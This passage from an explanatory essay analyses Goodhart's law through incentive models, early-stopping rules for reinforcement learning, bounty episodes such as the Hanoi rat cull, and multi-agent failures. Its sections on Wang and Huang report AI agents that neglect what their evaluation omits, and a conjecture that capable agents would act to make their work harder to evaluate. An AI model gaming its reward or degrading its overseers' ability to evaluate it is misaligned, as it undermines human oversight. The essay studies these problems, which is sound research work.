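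Freezing can help even if the proxy never changes. The school that starts with 2.5 in each subject has about 3 units of its budget unspent. If it must leave maths and music alone, a reading-only score leads it to spend those units on reading, and the total rises to 8.1. Once the school has used its whole budget, though, it can't improve any further under the freeze.

A designer could also use several proxies and require good results on all of them. This fails if all of them omit the same thing. A school that has to do well on separate reading and maths scores still drops music. But no single proxy has to cover everything. If one score covers reading and maths, another maths and music, and a third reading and music, a school that maximises its lowest score ends at 8.2.

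Neth's most modest suggestion is to optimise until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. The designer needs to know only whether the goal is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, because damage may appear late or have some other cause, such as a natural disaster. With an AI system, the designer must also be able to switch it off.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a rule for stopping training early without monitoring the goal. The designer sets a limit on how far the proxy might be from the goal, and training stops when further progress on the proxy could harm some goal within that limit. The tests used small simulated worlds, such as grids with rewards on some squares, and an algorithm that works out an agent's behaviour from a full description of its world. The rule prevented every decline,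 but between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward was lost on average, depending on the type of world. If the designer sets the limit too low, the rule may not prevent any decline.

That is a lot to give up to avoid an uncommon problem. Without the rule, the goal rose and then fell in only 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Karwowski and colleagues generated their goals and proxies at random, so we can't use the figure to predict how often a school's or an AI company's proxy will fail. But it shows that an imperfect proxy can still work under heavy optimisation, and that stopping early is worthwhile mainly where a decline would be very serious.

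### How much information a safe proxy needs

The astronomical amount of information that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* requires of a safe proxy comes from a lower bound:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. An outcome counts as a catastrophe if its value falls below a chosen safety threshold. D measures how far that threshold lies above the value an agent would produce by maximising an objective unrelated to the goal. The threshold cannot exceed the value of acting with no information, as an untrained robot does when it falls over and lies there.

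The factor 1/p appears because any one safe outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy must also rank a second outcome correctly, then a third, and so on. If any particular outcome is attainable only one time in a billion, the proxy must rank about a billion outcomes correctly.

Whether the total is too large to supply depends on D. If the threshold is 0.5 and an unrelated objective yields 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits, and a billion entries need about 290 megabytes, which a large company could supply. The paper reaches far higher totals by supposing that it might take terabytes to specify a single safe outcome. This assumes that safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare among all possible ones, which may be true for a superintelligent agent that can rearrange the world at will but is much less plausible for a school.

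The proof also assumes that an agent that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about any other. An extension of the proof allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. The designer must also fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, so the bound doesn't apply to a designer who corrects the proxy along the way. The paper suggests continual correction as a remedy.

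According to Goldilocks' Law, a theorem in the paper, limited capability can make an imperfect proxy useful. This holds for any amount of information above zero, provided that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. But the designer can't use the theorem to choose a proxy, decide how hard to optimize it or estimate how much there is to gain.

### Short of the maximum

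The theorem about omitted features describes only where optimisation ends. It gives no rate, and Neth accepts that a proxy may improve things in the short run. The school that starts with 2.5 in each subject and maximises reading is an example. If it spends its unused budget first, the total rises from 7.5 to 8.1. If it then takes equally from maths and music, the total stays above 7.5 until reading has made about two-thirds of its possible gain, then falls to 4.2 over the last third. A designer who looked only at the early results would have good reason to think the score was working.

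Real agents may also keep putting some effort into what the score omits because they care about the goal themselves. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that gives some weight to the score and some to the goal, and finds that it neglects the omitted features but doesn't necessarily abandon them. If the school gives equal weight to its reading score and to the full goal, it ends with 3.3 in reading and 2.3 in each of the others, for a total of 8.0. That total is higher than the one reached by adding maths to the score of a school that cares only about its score. The protection weakens if teachers come to care about the score for its own sake, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. It also weakens as the designer attaches more pay or prestige to the score, because a larger reward shifts more effort towards what the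 score covers.

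## Incentive models: distortion, noise and deliberate vagueness

If a larger reward draws more effort away from whatever a score omits, the designer has to decide how large the reward should be. Economists study this as a principal-agent problem. A principal (here, the designer) pays an agent whose effort it can't observe, so it has to base the pay on something it can measure.

### Why a fixed wage can beat a bonus

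In the standard version of the problem, the agent has one task, and the main drawback of a strong bonus is that it makes the agent's income depend on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks. One example was the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents, who preferred a fixed salary, expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

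In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures with some noise, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The designer pays a salary plus a bonus of α for each point on the test. The best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the gains to the goal from a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each activity becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring each becomes as the teacher does more of the other. σ² is the variance of the noise in the test, and r is the teacher's risk aversion, or dislike of an uncertain income.

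Suppose B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are all 1, and rσ² is 0.1. If the two activities don't affect each other, the best bonus is 0.91. If they compete for the teacher's energy, with C₁₂ at 0.5, it falls to 0.47. If each makes the other easier, with C₁₂ at −0.5, it rises to 1.40. If the activities compete and higher-order thinking is worth three times as much as basic skills, the best bonus is −0.47, so the designer would ideally penalise good test scores. But a teacher could avoid that penalty by letting the scores drop, which takes no effort, so in practice the best choice is no bonus, even if the test were perfectly accurate.

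The formula assumes that the teacher does some higher-order teaching without being paid extra for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar assumption about a builder remodelling a house. The builder doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours for a fixed fee, and will divide those hours however the homeowner asks between finishing by the agreed date and providing care and good advice, which nobody can measure. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, gives the builder a reason to put every hour into speed, and a job done with no care at all is worthless. The homeowner should therefore pay a fixed fee, even to a builder who doesn't mind risk.

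The result is this extreme because, in the model, the builder finds an hour of careful work exactly as burdensome as an hour of fast work. A builder who took some pride in careful work wouldn't abandon it for a tiny bonus. The model is a good reason to keep bonuses small where important work goes unmeasured, but a weaker reason to pay none.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found a way to keep a narrow measure and a strong bonus. An employer with two workers should give one the easily measured tasks and the other the hard-to-measure tasks, and tie the first worker's pay more closely to results. For example, one teacher could drill basic skills for a bonus while a colleague taught higher-order thinking on a salary. The first teacher would then have no unmeasured work to neglect, provided that the two kinds of teaching can be separated.

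### Distortion and noise

The economist George Baker developed a related model in 1992, in which an imperfect measure leads the agent to put effort in the wrong places. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, later described measures by two quantities, distortion and risk. The formula appears in Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*. Let f be the list of how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the goal, and g the list of how much it adds to the measure. If effort costs the agent half the sum of the squared efforts, the best reward per unit of the measure is

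α* = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²) = |f||g| cos θ / (|g|² + rσ²)

Here f·g is the sum of the products of matching entries, |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two lists treated as arrows, and θ is the angle between them. Baker uses this angle to quantify distortion. At zero degrees, the performance measure rewards tasks in exactly the proportions that serve the goal. At 90 degrees, effort that raises the measure does nothing for the goal on balance, and the best reward is zero.

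With the best reward in place, the surplus (the value of the work minus the costs of effort and risk) is

surplus = (|f|²/2) × cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²)

The first factor is the surplus from a perfect measure, the second is the share that remains after distortion, and the third is the share that remains after noise. Because the shares multiply, reducing noise cannot recover the surplus lost to distortion.

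In one example, an agent has a risk aversion of 1 and two equally important tasks, so f = (1, 1) and a perfect measure yields a surplus of 1. A narrow measure covers only one task and has a noise variance of 0.1. A broad measure adds up both tasks.

| Measure | Noise variance | Best reward | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Both tasks | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both tasks | 2.4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
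| One task, which the agent can also game | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Both tasks, each of which the agent can also game | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The broad measure does better until its noise variance reaches 2.4, which is 24 times the narrow measure's. That threshold depends on the units, and would be 0.6 if the broad measure were the average of the two tasks instead of their total. The threshold also depends on the agent's risk aversion, dropping to 1.4 when that is 2 and rising to 20.4 when it is 0.1.

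The last two rows add gaming. In 1989, for example, a South Carolina teacher gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. Each form of gaming is an extra activity that raises the measure as much as honest work does, takes as much effort and adds nothing to the goal. If only the second task can be gamed, the broad measure's surplus is 0.65. If both can be gamed, the broad measure is barely better than a narrow measure that can't be gamed, and it loses that advantage once its noise variance exceeds 0.4. Wider coverage therefore justifies a lot of extra noise, but much less if every new component can be gamed as easily as it can be improved.

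The formula doesn't distinguish between covering more tasks and measuring something closer to the final outcome. A score that adds up both tasks has the same g as a final outcome to which both tasks contribute equally, though the final outcome will usually be noisier. Imprecision enters the formula only as noise, which always lowers the surplus if the agent is risk-averse.

The evidence gives little support to the model's prediction that employers should tie pay less closely to results where results depend more on luck. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) reviewed eleven studies of executives. Three found this pattern, three found the opposite and five found no significant relationship. In three studies of sharecropping, farmers kept a larger share of the crop where returns were riskier. Firms were also more likely to franchise their outlets in riskier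 settings, and franchising ties the operator's income closely to results.

Prendergast's explanation is that employers in uncertain settings often don't know what the agent should do. A construction company that knows Canada well can tell its manager there what to do, check that it gets done and pay a salary. It knows little about Armenia, so it leaves decisions to the local manager and ties their pay to the project's profits. This favours measures close to the final outcome in the places where outcomes are noisiest. But Prendergast adds that the argument depends on a good measure of the outcome, and that its conclusion can reverse if accounts are easier to falsify in Armenia than in Canada.

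Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that a measure can influence behaviour even if no bonus depends on it. A teacher on a fixed salary may still teach to the test because good scores suggest talent, and talent leads to better pay later. They also show that rewarding a distorted measure can be better than rewarding an undistorted one when reputation already encourages some of the work. In the two-task example, suppose concern for reputation already leads the agent to put 0.8 units of effort into the second task. Rewarding only the first task then yields a surplus of 0.93, against 0.82 for an equally precise measure of both, ignoring any risk that reputation itself adds. A designer therefore can't tell how broad a measure should be without knowing what else motivates the agent.

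### Agents judged on a finite set of signals

Wang and Huang apply the multitask model to AI systems. Their agent acts as if it gave each feature of its work a weight. A feature that the evaluation covers gets the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is the feature's value to the designer, r is the reward attached to it and λ is how far rewards drive the agent's behaviour. A feature that the evaluation omits gets only (1 − λ)w, so the agent neglects it. Wang and Huang prove that this happens whatever the training method, as long as the agent responds to its evaluation and has limited resources.

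They also divide each feature's weight by w to get a distortion index. An AI developer can often calculate it before releasing a system, because it can inspect its own automated evaluator in a way that an employer can't inspect a human judge. Wang and Huang read an index above 1 as a warning of too much effort on a covered feature, and one below 1 as a warning of too little. This reading can be wrong when total effort is fixed. Suppose three equally valuable features have indices of 1.1, 3 and 0.5, and quality rises with the square root of effort. The designer wants a third of the effort on each, but the agent puts 86 per cent into the second feature and only 12 per cent into the first, even though the first has an index above 1. The index is therefore useful for ranking features, but not for telling which of them get too little effort.

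Another of their results concerns AI agents that use tools, such as a search engine or a code editor. An agent can use each tool, and each pair of tools, well or badly. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 55 things to evaluate and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer that can run five checks per tool covers 91 per cent of them with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100. Coverage shrinks towards zero as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of their number. How fast it shrinks depends on how many pairs interact. If only a tenth of them do, the same developer still covers 84 per cent with 100 tools.

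An evaluation can produce a single number that depends on many features. The broad measure in the two-task example is one such number, and it achieves 95 per cent of the possible surplus because both tasks raise it in the right proportions. Wang and Huang reject the idea that one overall score could judge everything at once, arguing that it loses the most information because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. This confuses how many numbers an evaluation produces with how many features affect them. An overall score fails if it ignores some features or weights them badly, and an evaluation that reports fifty numbers can fail in the same way.

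They also conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable agent would start spending effort to make its work harder to evaluate. Extra coverage would then help less, because the agent could reduce the coverage again.

### Random weights

An evaluator that can't check everything can check a few things at random. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service examinations in 1830, arguing that candidates who couldn't predict the questions would have to study the whole syllabus. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) worked out when such a scheme does better than one whose weights the agent knows in advance.

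In Ederer and colleagues' model, an agent has two tasks and finds one of them easier, but the designer doesn't know which. Each unit of effort on the harder task is λ times as burdensome as one on the easier task. The designer wants both tasks done and pays a fixed rate per point on each. If the rates are equal and public, the agent does only the easier task. Offering a choice of two contracts, each paying more for a different task, doesn't solve this, because agents choose the contract that pays more for the task they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of transparent contracts of this kind can get both types of agent to work on both tasks.

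In the opaque scheme, a coin toss decides which task earns the full rate β, while the other earns only a fraction k of it. The agent knows the odds but has to do the work before learning the result. An agent who has neglected the favoured task will be badly paid, and a risk-averse agent insures against this by doing some of both. If the agent works on both tasks, the gap between the two efforts is

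gap = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / (rβ(1 − k))

Suppose the harder task costs 20 per cent more, β is 1 and the task not picked by the coin toss earns nothing. An agent with a risk aversion of 4 puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. With a risk aversion of 1, the split is 0.31 and 0.12. If risk aversion is below about 0.4, the agent does only the easier task. An agent who doesn't mind risk cares only about the average rates, which are equal, so the coin toss has no effect.

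The designer also has to pay a risk-averse agent more to accept the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues show that a transparent scheme is better unless three conditions all hold. The agent must know something the designer doesn't about which task is easier. The agent must be risk-averse enough that the coin toss leads it to do some work on both tasks. The designer's desire for balance must outweigh the agent's preference for the easier task. A designer who already knows which task the agent dislikes should pay more for that task instead.

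When all three hold, opacity does best if the designer can induce balanced effort at little cost. This happens when the agent only slightly prefers one task, when the agent is very risk-averse and the measures are precise, or when the errors in the two measures are small or rise and fall together. Lopsided weights stop those errors from cancelling, but this matters little if they are tiny or wouldn't have cancelled anyway. In the limit, and provided the designer values balance enough, the opaque scheme does as well as if the designer knew which task the agent found easier. This supports uncertain weights on accurate measures, not inaccurate or ill-defined measures.

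The case for opacity relies on ruling out more complicated pay rules. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that, for any such coin toss, some transparent contract with a curved pay schedule would give the agent the same incentives at a lower cost. They exclude it because it would be hard to describe and understand. That is reasonable for many jobs, but some transparent rules that encourage balance are simple. For example, a school judged on the lower of two published scores has a reason to keep both up. Randomising may also be ineffective if each task can only succeed or fail. In an earlier model of such tasks, by Glenn MacDonald and Leslie Marx, randomising would give even a risk-averse agent no reason to balance its efforts.

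The designer may also wait to see the results before choosing which task to reward more. In an earlier version of their paper, Ederer and colleagues found that this did at least as well as the coin toss. An agent who concentrates on one task makes the designer more likely to pay more for the other, so the agent balances effort more evenly and faces less risk. The designer still chooses between two formulas that the agent knows in advance. None of these results covers a designer who is vague about the formulas themselves. Whether real people respond to uncertainty by balancing their work has to be tested in experiments.

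### Relying less on a signal that people can manipulate

A designer may also use a measure to estimate something about people, as a school does with an entrance exam. In a 2014 model cited by Ederer and colleagues, Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik show how gaming makes such a measure less informative when people differ in their ability to game it and only they know their own ability. Frankel and Kartik, and also Christopher Hennessy and Charles Goodhart himself, use further models to show when a designer should respond less to data that people can manipulate.

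A small example shows why. Suppose a candidate's mark is the sum of ability, which has a variance of 1, and the effect of coaching. The school estimates ability by subtracting the average effect of coaching from the mark and multiplying the result by b. Families buy more coaching when marks count for more, so the effect of coaching on a candidate's mark is b times the candidate's responsiveness to coaching, which also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to ability. The average squared error of the estimate is then (1 − b)² + b⁴.

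Before anyone bought coaching, the school could set b to 1 and make no error. If it keeps b at 1 once coaching begins, the error is 1, which is as bad as ignoring the exam. If it refits its formula to new data every year, b settles at about 0.68 and the error at 0.32. The best it can do is commit to a b of 0.59, which gives an error of 0.29. That commitment is hard to keep because families buy less coaching when b is 0.59, so marks become more reliable and the latest data support raising b to 0.74. If families expect the school to raise it, they buy more coaching and b ends up back at 0.68.

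The only reason for the school to hold back is that coaching helps some candidates more than others. If coaching raised every mark by the same amount, the school could subtract that amount and keep relying fully on the exam, although the families would have wasted their money. Holding back reduces the optimisation pressure on the exam without making it broader, closer to the goal or fuzzier.

### Judgement, favouritism and broken promises

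A manager's judgement can take account of work that no formula covers, but a worker can't easily enforce a promise based on it. In the example of the agent with two equally valuable tasks, the manager might see how well the agent does both but be unable to prove it in court. The manager promises a bonus of 1 if the agent puts a unit of effort into each task, which is just enough to compensate the agent for that effort. The surplus is 1, compared with 0.45 under the narrow measure. But at the end of the year, the manager can avoid paying the bonus by claiming that the work was poor.

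If the agent would never trust the manager again, breaking the promise saves the manager 1 now but loses about 0.55 in each later year. The manager therefore gains by keeping it only if the relationship is likely to last at least about two more years. A better narrow measure makes the promise less credible, because the manager loses less by falling back on that measure. If the narrow measure yielded 0.9, the relationship would have to last about another ten years. Promises to reward by judgement are most believable in long relationships and where the formal alternatives are poor.

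An honest manager may still have favourites, and employees may put effort into becoming favourites. Manheim expects judgement to encourage flattery and attempts to look busier than one is. If colleagues rate each other for a fixed pool of rewards, they may also undermine one another. Kaarbøe and Olsen use a similar concern to explain why organisations sometimes promote people by a bureaucratic rule, based only on results they can verify. An employer that considers everything it knows will choose the most able candidate more often, but its staff may then work on whatever makes them look able, even if it is worth little to the employer. The bureaucratic rule removes that incentive but risks promoting the wrong person. It is the better choice when that risk is small and the efforts to impress are wasteful.

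### Manheim's remedies and their costs

Manheim sets out a list of ways to make measures harder to game, none of them free:

| Remedy | How it is meant to help | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification | Gives some weight to neglected parts of the goal | Each new measure needs its own check for gaming, and agents may not know what to aim for |
| Secrecy | Agents can't aim at a rule they don't know | Agents trust the system less, and the rule tends to leak |
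| Randomisation | Makes gaming any one component less rewarding | The weights no longer match what matters, and the result can seem unfair |
| Choice after the fact | Lets the designer drop components that agents have gamed | Feedback comes late, and the designer may abuse the choice |
| Human judgement | Picks up things that are missing from the data | It takes up evaluators' time and invites flattery |
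| Limits on maximisation | Ends the reward once the agent meets a standard | Agents may stop there, and the limit may become a target |

Adding measures helps most when the existing ones give no weight to part of the goal. Manheim argues that even a crude measure of that part can be valuable. Recording the hours spent on art, for example, would at least discourage a school from dropping it. This agrees with Baker's model, in which a noisy measure of both tasks can beat a precise measure of one. But extra tests take up lesson time, which the model leaves out.

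Limits on maximisation work best when increases in the measured quantity stop being useful beyond some point. A salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a sales target has less reason to pester customers after reaching it than one who earns commission on every sale. Limits can also backfire. Manheim cites a cap on airline crews' working hours that airlines began to treat as a target, scheduling crews as close to it as they could. Some crews may have ended up working longer than before.

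Some of the remedies work better together. A designer who chooses the weights after the work is done may favour friends, but can avoid that suspicion by announcing in advance that a lottery will set them. This is essentially the coin toss that Ederer and colleagues studied. The designer can repeat the lottery every year because its odds are already public, whereas secrecy weakens as agents see who gets rewarded. A designer with an audit measure can also give different groups different weights at random, then compare the groups on that measure to learn which weights worked.

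## When many agents pursue their own measures in one system

A designer writing a contract for one agent can treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed. When several parties act on the same system, each needs to predict what the others will do. A measure can then fail because one party predicts the others' behaviour well, or because none of them tries to predict it.

### Acting before the designer selects

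In adversarial Goodhart, an agent knows which measure the designer will use and acts first. Manheim and Garrabrant write the designer's measure as M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is an error, as in the entrance exam. The agent has a different goal, H, and selects in advance for states in which H × X is high.

Suppose a city ranks building projects by their estimated public benefit, and a contractor knows which estimates are wrong. Each project is either profitable or loss-making for the contractor, and either overestimated or underestimated by the city, with all four combinations equally common. The contractor withdraws the profitable projects that the city underestimates and the loss-making ones that it overestimates. Half of the remaining projects are still profitable, so the list as a whole looks normal. But the city picks from the top, where the overestimated projects are, and all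 of those are now profitable, so the contractor has steered the city's choice without changing any estimate.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives an example from electricity markets. Some grids set prices with a known optimisation formula, so a company that owns power plants can time their maintenance to move the price in its favour. According to Manheim, Enron did this legally.

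### Bounties on cobras and rats

In the cobra effect, the designer creates the problem by offering a reward. The agent adds the designer's measure to its own aims and looks for ways to raise it that the designer overlooked. An official who pays for dead cobras assumes they come from hunting. When people breed cobras for the reward, they add a second source, which changes the causal structure behind the count. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from cases where a reward only makes agents select harder among existing options, as hunters would if they brought in only the old, slow snakes that rarely bit anyone.

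The story behind the name is doubtful. In it, British officials in colonial India offer a bounty on cobras and end up with more of them. Manheim and Garrabrant call the episode "supposed", and John and colleagues cite a 2001 work for it.

Hanoi's rat bounty is much better documented. In 1902 French officials who feared bubonic plague paid rat catchers for each dead rat, then offered the whole population one cent per tail. In *World History Connected*, the historian Michael Vann describes finding an archive file of 100 to 120 sheets listing the daily kills in each district from the spring to July. The count rose from about 500 a day to a peak above 20,000. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* gives 20,112 for 21 June.

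John and colleagues, drawing on Vann's research, report that people soon saw live rats without tails, and that some residents were farming rats for the bounty. When the city ended the programme, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged. The daily sheets show that the hunt was huge, but they count only kills, so we can't use them to work out what share of the rats came from farms.

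### Failures that need no ill will

Manheim's paper is about interacting machine-learning systems, though many of its examples involve people. It lists five ways agents can defeat their own purposes because of what other agents do. Two of them, accidental steering and coordination failure, can occur among agents that aim to benefit one another.

**Accidental steering** happens when several agents together change a system in ways that at least one of them didn't anticipate. In one of Manheim's models, each agent i controls a quantity xᵢ, which is also its metric, and all of them share the goal

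G = a + Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ ≤ T, and G = a − Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ > T

Suppose there are ten agents, a is 0 and the limit T is 50. At 4 units each, the total is 40 and the goal is +40; at 5 each, the goal is +50. Up to this point, every extra unit from any agent raises the goal by exactly one, so the metrics look perfect. If all ten agents then go from 5 to 6, every metric improves by a fifth, but the total rises to 60, above the limit, and the shared goal drops to −60.

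This is extremal Goodhart with the optimization divided among ten agents. No agent sees the others' quantities, so none can tell how much room is left. When each agent produces 5 units, the total of 50 leaves no room, and one more unit from any agent would take the goal to −51. A cap of 5 units per agent would prevent the collapse only until an eleventh agent joined and brought the total to 55. Manheim compares this to fishing fleets in separate regions that each watch their local catch while the whole population nears collapse.

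Even very simple agents can together drive a price out of control. Two pricing programs on Amazon once raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars, because each set its price from the other's. If one program always sets its price 1 per cent below its rival's, and the rival then sets its own 25 per cent above that, a $50 book passes $20 million after 61 rounds.

**Coordination failure** happens when agents clash even though their goals are compatible. Manheim's model divides a fixed resource in proportion to what each agent bids, and money spent on bids can't be spent on using the resource. Suppose ten research groups have 10 units of money each and bid for 100 hours on a telescope, with a minimum bid of 1. A group's output is the square root of the product of its hours and its remaining money. If all of them bid 1, each gets 10 hours and produces 9.5. If one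 group raises its bid to 2 while the others stay at 1, it gets 18 hours and produces 12.1. But if every group bids to maximise its own output, the bids settle at about 4.7, and each group still gets 10 hours but produces only 7.3.

All ten would be better off if everyone bid low. Manheim points out that the waste can occur even among agents who want the whole field to succeed, if they disagree about which projects deserve the resource. His example is grant applications, which he thinks sometimes take enough effort to cause a net loss.

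The other three failures involve an opponent. In **adversarial optimisation**, the opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model. For instance, if a buyer always picks the highest score, a seller can offer poor goods whose scores are very noisy, and some will score well by luck. In **input spoofing and filtering**, the opponent plants false evidence or hides true evidence, as when a restaurant posts fake reviews or discourages unhappy customers from reviewing it. In **goal co-option**, the opponent controls the machinery the victim depends on and can directly rewrite its reward, data or output.

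Manheim argues that complex systems can't fully escape these failures, because an agent's model of the system would have to include other agents who are also modelling that agent. In Texas Hold'em poker, adding a third player multiplies the number of possible deals by roughly a thousand, even before any betting. This is a good argument against perfect control, but we can't use it to predict how often failures will be serious. Manheim described those seen by 2018 as minimally disruptive.

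### Selection for poor scientific methods

Manheim's examples of accidental steering include a simulation in which honest scientists degrade their own field. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modelled 100 laboratories that never cheat and never adjust their methods to suit incentives. Each lab has a power W, its chance of detecting a true effect, and a level of effort e between 1 and 100. Greater effort makes research slower but more reliable:

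chance of starting a study in each time step = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

chance that a false hypothesis gets a positive result = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

In the simulation, one new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish new findings only if they are positive. After each time step, the oldest of ten randomly drawn labs closes. Then the lab with the best publication record among another random ten founds a new lab, which inherits its founder's methods with small random changes.

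With W at 0.8, the formulas give these results for 1,000 time steps:

| Effort | Studies | Published findings | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (the starting level) | 625 | 78 | 50 | 28 |
| 1 (the minimum) | 1,000 | 680 | 80 | 600 |

The careless lab publishes almost nine times as much, so it has far more descendants. It also makes more true discoveries, but readers can't tell them from the 600 false ones.

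When Smaldino and McElreath held power constant and let effort evolve, effort fell and false discoveries rose. When they held effort constant and let power evolve, labs eventually got positive results for every hypothesis they tested. Methods that produce more papers spread because the labs that use them multiply, without anyone in the model intending these outcomes.

The model also includes replication, in which labs repeat earlier studies. When a replication failed, the original lab lost 100 times what it had gained from the finding. Effort fell more slowly when half of all studies were replications, but it still reached its minimum because some careless labs escaped being checked and did best.

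Smaldino and McElreath (2023) later corrected a coding error and reported that their conclusions still held. The error had stopped labs from using their own replication rates in the runs where those rates were supposed to evolve. It couldn't affect the runs with a fixed rate, because every lab's own rate in those runs was the same as the starting one. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes an attempt to rebuild the model, at first without the original authors' involvement.

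The evidence from real science is weaker than the logic of the model. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period despite repeated appeals from statisticians. This fits a system that rewards quick studies, but the simulation predicts that methods get worse, and the reviews show only that they failed to get better.

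### What motivation can hold back

The labs in that simulation do not choose how they work. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) keeps the selection of methods but adds agents who choose their effort and care somewhat about the goal.

Each agent has a practice, represented by an angle θ, and puts in effort e. If γ is the angle between proxy and goal, the agent produces

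proxy value = e cos θ, and goal value = e cos(γ − θ)

When γ is 45°, an agent that directs 10 units of effort halfway between the proxy and the goal (θ = 22.5°) scores 9.2 on both. If it turns fully towards the proxy, the proxy score it competes on rises by 8 per cent to 10, while its contribution to the goal falls by 23 per cent to 7.1.

In the model, a fraction c of the agents fall below a survival threshold, which rises as their rivals improve. These agents risk dropping out. Newcomers replace those that do, copying a winner's practice with small random changes. Agents weigh the effort required against their place relative to the threshold and their satisfaction from serving the goal. The model counts a loss 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, following experiments on how people respond to gains and losses.

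Over 100 time steps, with agents who didn't care about the goal, the goal was best served when about 60 per cent of agents were losing. Milder competition produced less effort. Harsher competition made many agents give up, and those whose practices best served the goal tended to give up first, even if they were talented. When γ was 90°, so that pure proxy work did nothing for the goal, 60 per cent still looked ideal when judged by the proxy, but the goal was best served when far fewer agents were losing.

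When agents cared about the goal, practices drifted towards the proxy over 10,000 steps but stopped short of it. Agents who drifted further got so little satisfaction from their work that they put in too little effort to survive. Harsher competition made the system settle sooner, but at the same point. Braganza calls the result "lock-in", meaning that everyone values the goal and knows they are contributing little to it, yet the system stays as it is.

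The result about motivation is more robust than the one about the best amount of competition. When Braganza made the agents' response to winning and losing linear and changed the selection rule, the peak at moderate competition disappeared, but motivation still limited the drift. Letting agents choose their own practices about doubled their final distance from pure proxy work. Braganza didn't fit the model to any real field, so the 60 per cent failure rate is not a recommendation.

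### One mechanism for biology and society

John and colleagues propose that a single mechanism explains cases as different as school tests, drug addiction and peacocks' tails. The mechanism requires a regulator with a goal, agents, and a proxy that the regulator uses to reward or select them. Pressure towards failure arises when both the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal equally well.

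The agents needn't have intentions. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, so the newborns race to reach one. In one case, 18 newborn opossums reached a pouch and competed for 13 teats. The race favours healthy young, but also those that grow strong forearms at the expense of the rest of their bodies. John and colleagues treat speed as the mother's proxy for quality, and the strong forearms as a way of gaming that proxy.

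They also describe a "proxy treadmill", in which agents find a trick, the regulator demands more or adds criteria, and agents find another trick. A regulator may be unable to leave the treadmill on its own. When Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, no other university followed, students ranked Princeton lower, and it abandoned the policy.

On this account, proxies stay useful because selection acts on the regulator. A company that rewards its sales staff for worthless phone calls will lose money and may go bankrupt. Braganza doubts that this protects whole societies, because it is unclear what would select among them. Milind Watve, an independent researcher, makes a related point about universities in a reply to John and colleagues. Authors, journals and funders all benefit from citation measures, and nobody above them has the objective view of scientific progress needed to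 correct them.

Other replies question whether the proposal's examples all belong together. Nonacs argues that some of the biological cases aren't failures, because a peahen whose sons inherit attractive tails will have more grandchildren. John and colleagues accept this view as valid and answer that any claim of failure depends on whose goal is meant. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can use the theory to identify a failure without first choosing a goal.

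The psychologists Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers describe a case that is harder for the theory to explain. A child who hears "time to put the tablet down" may lay it on the table and keep watching. The parent's goal is clear, but the child chooses to misunderstand it. More precise wording would only give the child new loopholes. Saying "you know what I mean" might work on a child, but it would not affect a machine that maximises a formula.

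The two conditions are so common that they are little help in predicting which measures will fail, or how badly. John and colleagues also expect failure to become more likely as systems grow more complex, but they say this still needs rigorous testing.

### Breadth and vagueness among rivals

With many agents, a measure close to the goal may not show who did what. Hanoi's officials wanted fewer rats, but John and colleagues point out that even with a perfect rat census, the officials couldn't have known whom to pay. In the threshold model, if each of the ten agents were paid a tenth of the shared goal, the collapse would lower everyone's income. But an agent's reward for a useful unit of work would also fall to a tenth of that work's value.

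Wider coverage doesn't fix the threshold problem either. A score that added up all ten agents' quantities would rise from 50 to 60 while the goal collapsed. Publishing the total could still help agents who knew the limit, because they could see when to stop.

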